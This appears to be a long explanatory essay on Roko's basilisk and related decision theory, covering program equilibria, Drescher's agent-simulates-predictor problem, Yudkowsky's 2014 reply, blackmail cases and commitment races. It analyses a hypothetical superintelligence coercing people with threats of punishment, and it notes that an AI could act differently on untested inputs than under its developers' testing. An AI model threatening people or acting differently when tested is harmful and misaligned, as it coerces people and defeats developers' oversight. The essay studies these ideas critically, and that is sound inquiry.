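Proving things about a program may be impossible if it is a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give this as a reason to return to simulation, which works on a program nobody can interpret.

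Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, had already found a simple way to stop the regress. His program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against εGroundedFairBot and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs play, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the nested copies cooperates outright. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so on up the chain until both players cooperate. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

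The expected depth is easy to calculate. Let *d* be the average number of nested simulations that one player's program sets off. With probability ε there are none, and with probability 1 − ε there is one, plus another *d* on average. So *d* = (1 − ε)(1 + *d*), which gives

*d* = (1 − ε)/ε.

For ε = 0.1, the average is nine simulations, and about one run in 200 has a chain of 50 or more. For ε = 0.001, the average is 999. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that gives the program in a few lines of Python, mentions long run times as a drawback.

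A smaller ε makes the program slower but harder to exploit. With the payoffs above and ε = 0.1, an opponent that always defects gets 3 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, while one that always cooperates gets 2. Cooperating is the better reply as long as ε is below one half, so two copies of the program form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) makes the same point. For cooperation to be the better reply, one player's cooperation has to make the other's more than 50 percentage points more likely. The same requirement applied to the imperfect twins, who needed to agree 75% of the time.

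With more than two players, the method can start too many simulations. If each program simulates two others with probability 0.9 each, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the tenth generation alone would contain more than 350. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits in advance how deep the simulations go. In their scheme, a simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation. If it could, it might cooperate only when it was being tested.

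In the basilisk scenario, the human doesn't need random stopping to avoid an endless loop, because she has no copy of the AI's program to run. Oesterheld told Filan that he may have some vague model of how another person's brain works, but there is no source code and he can't really run it. The human is even less able to model a machine that nobody has built.

### Agent simulates predictor

In 2010, the AI researcher Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power does the agent harm. The predictor is weak. It cannot run a detailed simulation of the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how powerful it is. The agent is strong enough to simulate the predictor completely. The reasoning then goes as follows:

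1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns for certain whether box B is full.
2. The contents are now a known fact, so they no longer seem to depend on what the agent chooses.
3. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes gives $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor cannot reproduce the agent's simulation, but it can follow this argument. It predicts that the agent will take both boxes, and it leaves box B empty.

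The agent gets $1,000. Its simulation and the prediction were both accurate. It would have done better with a decision procedure that took one box here, provided the predictor could tell that it would.

The case is awkward because Drescher's agent is updateless, and updateless agents usually take one box. But this agent worked out the box's contents by pure computation, without looking inside, so ignoring its observations does not help.

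In formal versions of the problem, the outcome depends on which axioms the agent and the predictor use, as well as on their computing power. In one version, the predictor searches for proofs in PA and the agent searches for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything PA proves is true. The agent can then prove that if it takes one box, the predictor has found a proof of this and filled box B, so it takes one box and gets the million. In another version, they swap axioms, and the agent searches far enough to work out everything the predictor does. The agent can calculate the prediction, but its axioms are too weak to prove that the predictor is reliable, so it takes both boxes and finds box B empty. Knowing the prediction helped the agent less than being able to prove that the prediction depended on its choice would have.

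In a related game, a human plays against a much better predictor. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the human barely understands her opponent's decision theory but remembers that it predicts very well. She writes 9, expecting the opponent to foresee this and write 1, which it does. The opponent's skill at prediction helps her because only the opponent can adjust to the other player's choice.

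### The human as the weak predictor

Drescher's problem can be applied to the basilisk, although this application is not his and none of the papers above makes it. The human is the weak predictor. She cannot simulate the AI, but she can reason in general terms about how a superintelligence would decide. She helps to build the AI if she predicts that it will punish refusal, just as the predictor fills box B if it predicts that the agent will take one box. The AI is the strong agent. By the time it acts, it knows whether she helped, either from records or from a simulation of her. With the figures from the example of Alice and Bob, the AI's payoffs are:

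| | She helped | She refused |
|---|---|---|
| Punish refusal | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| Let refusal go | $1,000,000 | $0 |

An AI that acts on its knowledge of what she did needs to consider only one column, and like Bob under causal decision theory, it has nothing to gain by punishing her. The same is true under evidential decision theory. Casper (2020) points out in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that both kinds of agent, as usually defined, revise their plans as their situation changes, so they abandon a good policy when it calls for an act that no longer benefits them.

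A human who understands this much can correctly predict that such an AI will leave her alone, even without a detailed model of it. The AI therefore goes without any help that a believable threat would have brought. Greater intelligence doesn't solve this problem, because the more easily the AI can work out what she did, the less reason it has to treat her choice as open.

An updateless AI might punish her if her prediction depended on its policy. But Drescher's problem suggests that ordinary updatelessness may not be enough. The AI would have to ignore the records of what she did and avoid treating as settled whatever it could calculate about how people in 2010 would respond to Roko's argument. Yet it can't choose a sensible policy without estimating how likely they were to give in. There is no agreed account of which calculations such an agent should use.

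One suggested solution to Drescher's problem is for the agent to decide early, before it has done enough computation to simulate the predictor. Even a weak predictor can follow short reasoning, so the prediction can then depend on the agent's choice. A superintelligence that did this would fix its policy towards people of the past while it still knew very little about them. It could easily end up punishing people who had no way of tracking its policy, which would gain it nothing and leave it worse off. Another suggestion is for the agent to learn from experience. If it met many predictors one after another, it would notice that box B tends to be full when it takes only that box. A superintelligence can't learn this way from the people who lived before it, because it can't try different policies on them.

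The comparison also overstates what the human knows. Unlike Drescher's predictor, she does not know which decision theory the agent follows. Her prediction depends on whether people will build a superintelligence that acts on what it knows or one that is updateless, and general reasoning about superintelligence does not tell her which. People have more recently disputed whether a coarse model of the AI could still be enough.

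### What the human would need to know

FairBot and εGroundedFairBot need the opponent's source code and enough computing power to search for proofs about it or to run it. Drescher's predictor needs only a correct general description of how the agent decides. A person thinking about a future superintelligence has no code to read and can only guess at how it would decide.

Duclaux and colleagues analyse partial transparency. In their model, each program receives some information about the opponent's program instead of its code. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are exactly those of the ordinary game, where nobody can read anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then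 defect. In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation.

Part of the reasoning behind this theorem applies to each player separately. If a player can change its behaviour undetected, the opponent's response cannot depend on the change. A reader in 2010 received no information from the AI's code, because the code did not exist. The AI could therefore have any policy towards her without changing anything she saw. On this analysis, her responsiveness is zero, and the AI gains nothing from a policy of punishing her.

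A defender of the basilisk can still reply that any AI with the right goals and decision theory would reach the same policy. In the model's terms, no program with a different policy would be available to such an AI, so it would have no undetectable deviations. The reply is coherent, but it makes a very strong assumption about what people might build, and the defender would still need the derivation that Roko lacked.

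She might not need a strict proof. Filan reads the work on FairBot as a model of agents whose beliefs about each other are good but may fall short of proofs. He adds that something like Löb's theorem may or may not hold in that case. Levine points to logical induction, which assigns prices to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It sets the prices so that no trader with limited computing power and bounded risk can make unlimited profits by betting against them. Such a price could express a reasoned degree of confidence that a particular program cooperates. But for the basilisk, the statement would have to be about a particular program, or about every program that people might plausibly build.

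People predict one another without source code. Levine mentions tone of voice, body language and facial expression, as well as costlier devices such as contracts, treaties and audits. But Barasz and colleagues thought even our best efforts to read each other bear "only the slightest analogy" to their setup, and they drew no direct conclusions about humans. All of these cues and devices come from people or institutions that already exist.

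An AI's own developers are much better placed to predict it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who know their system well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them, which is enough to put the system in a situation like Newcomb's problem. But Duclaux and colleagues observe that if developers only test a system on sample inputs, it can behave differently on all the others without their noticing. It would be particularly hard to test how a system, once it is powerful enough to punish people, will treat those who refused to help before it existed. By the time the developers have a finished system to inspect, most of the choices that the threat was supposed to influence have already been made.

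## 2014: why an AI would rather be believed than carry out a threat

In July 2014, David Auerbach wrote in Slate that LessWrong's users were "freaked out by Roko's Basilisk". As *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out, he glossed over how many of them, if any, believed in it. Yudkowsky gave his own assessment on Reddit that year, and *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* dates one of his comments there about the basilisk to 4 August. In 2010 he had told Roko not to think about blackmailers in "sufficient detail". In the Reddit assessment, he explained what that detail would have to accomplish and why an AI would willingly do without it.

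He started from the commenters' objection that punishing people for past choices would waste resources. He did not rely on it because, he pointed out, most challenges to causal decision theory's answer to the prisoner's dilemma, including his own theory, also challenge this objection to the basilisk. He therefore needed an objection that would hold even if the AI followed a theory like his.

### An empty threat is cheaper

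Suppose an AI can influence people in the past through what they believe about it. It would most like them to believe that it will punish refusal, but it would also like to avoid using resources to punish anyone. If it can have both, it has no motive to carry out the punishment.

Yudkowsky compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. A player does best by defecting while the other player cooperates in the mistaken belief that she will cooperate if and only if he does. To rule this out, he needs very strong knowledge of how she decides. In the basilisk, the AI would defect by letting people believe in the punishment and then not punishing them. So the AI has a reason to carry out the punishment only if people can tell whether it really would.

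A shopkeeper who wants to deter thieves faces the same choice between a working camera and an empty housing with a red light on it. If thieves can't tell them apart, the empty housing deters just as many of them and costs less. She has a reason to pay for the working camera if thieves have learned to spot the fakes. A working camera also records faces, which may help her catch a thief before he comes back, but punishing people for what they did before the AI existed has no such use. The AI doesn't even have to put up a housing, because Roko and his readers supplied the belief that it would punish people themselves.

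Yudkowsky then claimed that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to become a blackmail target, even if they tried. He gave no proof, but argued that under his theory two players must know certain things about each other before they can cooperate, which is hard even when both want to. He thought two AIs that knew a lot about each other might manage it, but a human probably couldn't. He also asked why a human would try, since success would only give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats.

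That question points to a difference between trade and blackmail. Two players who want to cooperate both gain if each can verify what the other will do, but a target of blackmail gains nothing from being able to verify the threat. Being unable to tell a real punisher from someone pretending to be one protects her, because carrying out the punishment then gains the punisher nothing.

Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) reports that LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user who is frightened of the basilisk or something like it. The post reprints Yudkowsky's statement as still a fairly good explanation, and adds that vaguely imagining a future AI does not count as simulating one. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying to. But a person might know one fact about an AI's policy without simulating the AI. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger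 because it requires only that her knowledge, however she got it, doesn't let her tell an AI that would punish her from one that only pretends it would.

Yudkowsky wrote this somewhat reluctantly, because explaining an obstacle might help somebody get round it. He said there were other obstacles he was not discussing, in case his published reasoning was flawed. Horosphere (2026), in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, wonders whether he really has further objections or is just trying to reassure people. Nobody else can settle this, and objections that nobody can examine shouldn't carry much weight, so the published argument has to be judged on its own.

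### The same problem with missiles

Philosophers writing about deterrence had described a similar gap between making a threat and carrying it out. In Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, a defender threatens to retaliate against an unjust attack, and intends to do it. Retaliating could well be wrong, for instance because the attacker is insane or because it would seriously harm other people, but the intention to retaliate might prevent the attack.

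Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, describes the resulting paradox. It seems right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to fulfil it, because by then retaliation would only do further, useless harm. Lewis mentions that the philosopher Anthony Kenny resolved this by concluding that forming the intention is wrong, while David Gauthier concluded that fulfilling it is right. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, explains that Gauthier's arguments use situations where an agent maximizes its expected utility by intending an act but not by performing it. An updateless agent's behavior is close to what Gauthier defends, since it carries out a policy that was worth adopting even when the act itself no longer benefits the agent.

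But this assumes that the agent needed the real intention to get the benefit. In *Gauthier on Deterrence*, Vorobej imagines a nation A that tells a nation B it will retaliate with nuclear weapons if B attacks. A hopes to make an attack less likely by raising B's estimate of the chance of retaliation. Since B's estimate is what deters it, A could announce the policy, get the protection, and privately resolve never to fire, if B had no way of finding out what A would really do.

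In practice, B can watch A's exercises, study its chain of command and recruit spies in its defence ministry. A's real plans therefore have some influence on B's estimate, which gives A some reason to mean what it says. Nobody can observe or spy on a superintelligence that hasn't been built, and it can't make the announcement either.

### When a real threat pays

Yudkowsky gave no formula, but a small model shows what his argument requires. The model is an illustration and not his. It applies the calculation for Alice and Bob to a person who cannot read the AI's code:

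- *q*₁ is the chance that she helps if the AI would really punish refusal.
- *q*₀ is the chance that she helps if it would not.
- *G* is what her help is worth to the AI.
- *c* is what it costs the AI to punish her if she refuses.

Responsiveness is the difference *q*₁ − *q*₀. As with Alice and Bob, punishing is the better policy, judged before she has chosen, when

(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*G* > (1 − *q*₁)*c*.

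Suppose *G* is 1,000 and *c* is 1, where only the ratio matters. One person's help might make the AI only very slightly more likely to exist, but the AI might value its existence so highly that this small increase is worth a thousand times what it would lose by carrying out a punishment.

| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Value of the extra help | Average cost of punishing | Net gain from punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
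| 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.990 | −0.990 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 2 | 0.988 | 1.012 |
| 0.450 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.550 | −0.550 |
| 0.008 | 0.010 | −2 | 0.992 | −2.992 |

In the first row, she helps one time in a hundred whatever the AI's policy is. Out of a thousand people like her, ten help, which is worth 10,000 to the AI, and 990 refuse. The AI gets the 10,000 even if it punishes no one, so punishing the 990 would only reduce its total by 990.

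In the second row, two more people in every thousand help because the AI really does punish. Their help adds 2,000 and punishing the 988 who don't help subtracts 988, for a net gain of 1,012, or about 1.01 per person.

In the third row, people are much more frightened, and 45% would help. The AI would gain a lot from their help, but it would still lose by punishing the rest. In the last row, a real threat makes people less likely to help, as Roko's reaction suggests it might, and punishing is worst of all.

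The break-even point is easy to find. If *d* is the smallest difference that covers the cost, then *dG* = (1 − *q*₀ − *d*)*c*, which gives

*d* = (1 − *q*₀)*c*/(*G* + *c*).

With *q*₀ = 0.01, this is 0.99/1,001, or about 0.001. If the help were worth a million times what the AI would lose by carrying out a punishment, a difference of about one in a million would be enough.

Fear alone gives the AI no incentive to carry out the threat. But if the stakes are large, it would have an incentive even if people's behavior depended only very slightly on whether it would actually punish them. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires this dependence to be practically zero, and writers still dispute how small it is.

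### Fear and discernment

The two lessons fit together better if responsiveness is split into parts. Suppose that a person thinks about the AI and concludes either that it punishes refusal or that it doesn't. If it really does, she concludes this with probability *t*. If it doesn't, she wrongly concludes that it does with probability *f*. She helps with probability *h* if she concludes that it punishes, and otherwise she doesn't help. Then *q*₁ = *th* and *q*₀ = *fh*, so

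*q*₁ − *q*₀ = (*t* − *f*)*h*.

The difference *t* − *f* is her discernment, meaning how much her conclusion depends on the truth. Fear mostly affects *h*, although it may also make her suspect a punisher everywhere, which raises both *t* and *f*.

The profitable row of the table could describe a fairly calm person with good discernment. If she helps 2% of the time after concluding that the AI punishes, and she reaches that conclusion 60% of the time when it is true and 50% of the time when it is false, then *q*₁ is 0.012 and *q*₀ is 0.010. The 45% row could describe a terrified person with no discernment, who helps 90% of the time after reaching that conclusion but reaches it half the time whether or not it is true.

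Fear matters because it multiplies whatever discernment she has. Punishing her becomes worthwhile at a discernment of about five percentage points if she is calm, but at only about 0.06 of a percentage point if she is terrified. If her discernment is exactly zero, fear has no effect.

### Could punishment slightly raise the chance of help?

A commenter under Raemon's post asked why Yudkowsky's argument doesn't fail if the AI reasons that torture slightly increases the probability that people cooperate. If this makes the AI more likely to exist, the commenter suggested, the torture might be worthwhile.

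The commenter's arithmetic matches the second row of the table and is correct, and nothing in Yudkowsky's statement refutes it. But the objection assumes that torture raises the probability, when the obvious way to raise it is for people to believe in the torture, which they would have to do before the AI exists. Pointing to frightened people doesn't show that the torture itself, which would come later, makes a difference. To show that *q*₁ is greater than *q*₀, the objector has to explain why people would have believed in the torture less if it were never going to happen.

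One commenter in the discussion *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* distinguished between a blackmailer knowing that someone might give in and following through on the threat if she doesn't.

Horosphere tries to show that people's fear of the basilisk could give an AI an incentive to punish. If the AI and the people thinking about it all conclude that punishing is worthwhile, their conclusion may help to make it true, and the same could hold if they all conclude that it isn't. Horosphere thinks the first outcome is more likely, because many people find the basilisk deeply disturbing, and many of them remain disturbed after hearing the counterarguments. Horosphere expects some of them to act on that fear.

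This could be good evidence that *h* is above zero. When someone asked about people who are being acausally blackmailed, Horosphere replied that some people do try to appease the basilisk, whether or not it exists. The evidence is thin, and a commenter in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* believed the opposite, that nobody changes their investment in AI because of the basilisk. But even if Horosphere is right, it isn't obvious that people who stay frightened whatever arguments they hear are responding to what a superintelligence would do. They would presumably be just as frightened if every future superintelligence were going to be lenient.

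Horosphere also allows that an equally large group may have resolved not to comply. Suppose that half the population has *q*₁ = 0.012 and *q*₀ = 0.010, as before, and the other half always refuses. Punishing gains 1.012 for each person in the first half and loses 1 for each person in the second, so the average gain falls to 0.006. Higher-order modelling would let an AI tell the two groups apart and avoid punishing the second. An AI that modelled everyone this way might find nobody worth punishing.

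Horosphere better answers Yudkowsky's claim that nobody had the necessary knowledge when it argues that almost all of a superintelligence's mind is irrelevant to whether it punishes people. On this view, a human needs to understand only the part that makes this decision, and the argument for the basilisk supposedly contains all of that part.

Horosphere then considers an AI that works through the same argument in a sealed-off part of its mind, concludes that it should punish, and ignores that conclusion. A human who had followed only the argument couldn't tell this AI from one that would really punish. Horosphere answers that an AI following a logical decision theory couldn't separate its conclusion from its action in this way. The same reasoning determines what the human can rationally conclude and what it is rational for the AI to do, so if the AI can ignore the conclusion, the human was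 wrong to think the argument sound.

That may be true, but the human still can't tell whether her argument is sound, because someone with a mistaken argument can be just as confident. The reply would succeed if she could show that punishing would benefit the AI without first assuming that her own conclusion reflects the AI's policy. Horosphere does not show this, and admits that it is hard to conclude anything about the basilisk's existence with much certainty.

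Horosphere also suggests that the AI could reduce its loss by arranging to punish people only in universes with certain random, fairly improbable features. Suppose this means punishing one refuser in a hundred. If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both 0.01, the average loss falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the AI would lose even less by punishing nobody. If people do have some discernment, they would need more of it under this lottery, because they would have to distinguish an AI that punishes 1% of refusers from one that punishes none.

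Some arguments make people more afraid without changing the difference between *q*₁ and *q*₀. The post that opened *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* supposes that only one real person in 10,000 ever thinks about the basilisk, while almost everyone in a universe full of simulations built for the purpose would. Thinking about the basilisk would then favour the hypothesis that one is in a simulation by a factor of about 10,000. The post's author soon doubted this reasoning, and the hypothesis would remain unlikely if its initial probability were far below one in 10,000. Even if the argument is sound, it would frighten a real person living before the AI just as much if the AI later ran no simulations, so it raises *q*₁ and *q*₀ equally.

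### Once the AI exists

The inequality compares policies before anyone has helped or refused. An AI that follows causal decision theory makes its choice later, when each person's help has either arrived or failed to arrive. Nothing it does now can cause a person to have helped, so in deciding whether to punish her it counts *G* as zero. The condition for punishing becomes

0 > (1 − *q*₁)*c*,

which is false whatever *q*₁ is. Even perfect responsiveness would make no difference to this AI. Like the agent that simulates its predictor, it treats the earlier choice as a fixed fact.

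This applies only to help given before the AI existed. If the AI still needs people to run its power stations, it can threaten them openly, and a causal AI could have good reason to punish one person who refuses, because that may persuade the next. But these ordinary threats give it no reason to care what anyone thought about it in 2010.

One participant in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* proposed a way for even a causal AI to gain by punishing people for the past. The AI might suspect that it is in a simulation, and that the simulator will punish it unless it punishes those people. Punishing them now would then protect it later. But the simulator would also have to spend resources to carry out its threat, so it needs its own reason to do so. If that reason is fear of a further simulator, the same question arises again. Another commenter noted that this chain could continue until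 the heat death of the universe, in which case the fear would have been unfounded all along.

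## 2017 to 2022: refusing threats and racing to commit

A superintelligence that modelled a person from 2010 would learn both whether she had worried about it and how she responds to threats. Threatening someone who refuses all threats is pointless. In 2010 Yudkowsky called it obvious that one should ignore acausal blackmail, but he had no proof. In 2017 he and Soares worked through two cases of blackmail in their paper on functional decision theory.

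### Two blackmail letters

In one case, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that sends the target a letter and then publishes the information unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are always correct.

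Causal and evidential decision makers who receive the letter compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pay. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she starts the program. A functional decision maker reasons that if her decision procedure paid on seeing such a letter, the blackmailer would send one and she would lose $1,000, whereas if it refused, the blackmailer would leave her alone. She therefore refuses, and no letter comes. The causal and evidential decision makers would pay for the chance to commit to refusing in advance.

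Her refusal has limits. Let *e* be the chance that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for someone who pays. A refuser then loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average, and a payer loses $1,000 every time, so refusing is better as long as *e* is below 0.1%. At 0.09% the refuser's average loss is $900, and she refuses even with the letter in her hand, knowing that it came by mistake and will now cost her a million. At 0.11% the average loss is $1,100, and she pays. (The paper gives this last rate as 0.011%, almost certainly a slip, since the average loss would then be only $110.)

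For the basilisk, this means that the AI's skill at modelling people protects anyone who refuses to help, because an AI that predicts refusals more accurately makes fewer pointless threats. But the highest risk of punishment a refuser can accept is the burden of helping divided by the harm of the punishment, and a torturer can make that harm enormous. If the punishment is a million times worse for them than helping, refusing is the better policy only if the chance of being punished anyway is below one in a million.

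The other letter goes to a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house is infested with termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether it is, and writes to her only if either the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house is infested and she won't. An evidential decision maker pays, because once she has the letter, paying is a sign that the house is sound. But paying doesn't affect whether the house is infested. If the chance of infestation is *p*, a refuser loses *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and a payer loses an additional (1 − *p*) × $1,000. Causal and functional decision makers both refuse. In the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, the letter goes to an AI that trades stocks and estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million.

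A person might help to build a superintelligence because helping would be a reassuring sign, perhaps that it won't punish her. She would be making the same mistake as the homeowner who pays, which is to act for the sake of good news about something the act doesn't change.

### Threats, trades and what nobody has proved

The predictor in the termite case doesn't threaten to do anything, although Yudkowsky and Soares call the case blackmail. Someone who wants to refuse all threats and still make ordinary deals needs a way to tell the two apart, and no formal definition provides one.

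In 1984, Parfit suggested a test for distinguishing threats from warnings. If someone says she will do X unless you do Y, she is giving a warning if X would be worse for you but not for her, and making a threat if it would be worse for you both. On this test, an AI that punishes people when doing so is also worse for itself is carrying out a threat, while one that would enjoy punishing them is only following through on a warning. Underpaid workers who say they will strike are also making a threat, if the strike would cost them wages and the owner profits. An owner who refused on principle to negotiate under threat would never settle with them.

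Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that blackmail leaves its target worse off than if the blackmailer had taken no interest in her. If the threat comes from an AI that she might help create, it isn't clear whether to compare her situation with a world where the AI exists and ignores her or with one where nobody builds it.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes the same difficulty for an AI that wants to deter blackmail. The AI could publicly change its goals so that it strongly objects to giving in, and blackmailers who believed it would never give in would probably leave it alone. But it might still want to bribe some of its enemies to become allies, and it is hard to write a rule that forbids giving in to blackmail but allows such bribes.

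Nobody has shown that any logical decision theory is immune to blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that their functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, meaning roughly one where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. They could not think of a fair problem in which it loses, but they also had no precise definition of fairness. For example, someone might keep a copy of an agent that uses functional decision theory and punish anybody who acts as the copy does. The original agent would always be punished, while one that uses causal decision theory might not be, even though the punisher looks only at what agents do. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they did not know whether their theory was optimal, or even how to define optimality formally.

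Another question is whether to keep refusing when refusal has failed to deter a threat. Parfit imagined two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, which lets him make the other his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. Later the bomber briefly forgets that the other man has changed and threatens him to get a coconut. The other man refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but irrational to act on it in this case. A functional decision maker still refuses, as she does with the mistaken letter.

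### Committing before looking

If refusers are safe because threatening them is pointless, a threatener might respond by committing to punish refusal anyway. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes where this leads for agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation arose. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

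The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers drive towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at once, both crash. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has done.

One agent commits "before" another if the second has already learned or worked out that commitment when it makes its own choice, regardless of the dates. Someone born in 1980 can come second to a machine built a century later if she works out the machine's policy and adapts to it. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo thinks such agents have a strong incentive to do it early, while they still know too little to do it well.

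Commitments that look reasonable can also conflict. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies heavily but adopt different theories of fair bargaining, and they go to war when they meet many years later. One theory is the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose Ann and Ben divide $100, and Ben has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $66.67 and Ben $33.33, which is two thirds of the $100 and $50 they could have hoped for. If Ann insists on $66.67 and Ben on $50, their demands total $116.67, and each regards the other as a bully.

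Kokotajlo does not discuss the basilisk, but his account can be applied to both sides of it.

| | The AI settles its policy before modelling her | The AI models her first |
|---|---|---|
| She resolves to refuse before thinking about the AI | It may punish her, and both lose | It has nothing to gain from a threat |
| She first works out what the AI has committed to | She may give in | Each needs the other's answer first |

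The bottom row is the dangerous one for the human, which clarifies Yudkowsky's 2010 warning against thinking about blackmailers in detail. If she asks what the AI has committed to, she is choosing to move second, though she would still have to get the right answer, which she probably can't. The AI faces the same drawback if it models her carefully before it chooses. If it finds that she is stubborn, it has to adapt, much as the excellent predictor in the number game had to write 1 because its opponent had written 9.

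The AI could avoid this by not looking at what the other side has committed to. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that, in general, a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, and that a driver in Chicken can protect herself by wearing a blindfold. But an AI that chose its policy without this information, like one that decides before simulating its predictor, could commit itself to a lot of pointless punishment.

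### Accepting with probability 5/6

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. He used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to split $10 and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6. Yudkowsky would have the responder accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so he would have done better to ask for the fair amount.

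The same calculation works for any greedy demand. If he demands *d* dollars, she accepts with a probability just under 5/*d*.

| He demands | She accepts just under | He expects just under | She expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.01 | 99.8% | $5.00 | $4.98 |
| $6 | 83.3% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

The calculation doesn't include whether he has committed. Her chance of accepting stays the same even if he has sworn an oath or thrown away his steering wheel, so he gains nothing by committing first.

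Simpler policies do worse. The article *ultimatum game* notes that if she rejected everything below $5, two players whose ideas of a fair share differed by a cent would both get nothing. If she accepted everything, a proposer who could predict her would offer her almost nothing. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains that she also leaves the demander some of his expected gains, because his demand might be an honest mistake.

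In the ultimatum game, the proposer is entitled to some of the $10 being shared. Suppose more generally that the demander is fairly due *f*, and that the responder accepts a demand for *d* with a probability just under *f*/*d*. Someone who merely offers not to hurt her is due nothing, so *f* is zero and she should never give in, however small the demand. On this view, always refusing threats is a special case of the 5/6 rule. But she still has to decide whether *f* is zero, and an AI that was going to cure her children's diseases might claim that she owed it something in return.

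A threatener might try to get around the rule by making itself unable to respond to her. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compares such an agent to a boulder. It also considers someone who sends a boulder to bargain in his place, as some companies do with customer service staff who aren't authorized to give refunds. It suggests not making decisions in a way that rewards people for becoming boulders or sending them. This works if she treats the boulder as the result of someone's earlier decision, made in the hope that she would give in.

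### Doubts about the reply

Ann and Ben can use the rule too. If Ben thinks that Ann is due $50 and she demands $66.67, he accepts with a probability just under three quarters. This is much better than war, but about a quarter of the time they get nothing, even though neither has been unreasonable by their own standards. One participant in the later discussion pointed out that a proposer can also punish people for using a notion of fairness other than his, which gives them an incentive to adopt his. Yudkowsky expected sufficiently smart agents not to reward such manoeuvres. The participant doubted that most superintelligences would share this attitude, since it is itself a notion of fairness that they might not start out with.

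Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these cases well. He was less confident about the AIs people will actually build, which might pick up cruder ideas of rationality from textbooks or training. Some agents may have committed themselves before one meets them, and refusing them has bad consequences even if refusal was the right policy to adopt.

Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, said that he did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't resolve this basic structural issue either. He had meant only to describe what a solution should look like. The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that one policy resists one kind of greedy demand, not how to resist threats in general.

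Wei Dai also doubted that people are good at refusing threats. He wrote that many give in even to empty ones, such as the threat of hell. Humans can't commit themselves by altering their code, as an AI can, so they have to rely on resolutions they may not keep. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, but was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

This is a problem for someone who wants to rely on a policy of refusing threats. If a superintelligence modelled her and predicted that she would give in after three bad nights, it would disregard her announcement that she never gives in. But even if she does sometimes give in, she can still be a poor target, as long as her lapses don't depend on what the AI would actually do.

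### Why knowing the theory is not enough for a deal

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares rejected the hope that humans could use logical decision theories to strike a bargain with a superintelligence without communicating with it. His standard example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It cooperates with its twin only because that gets it more paperclips, and it would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

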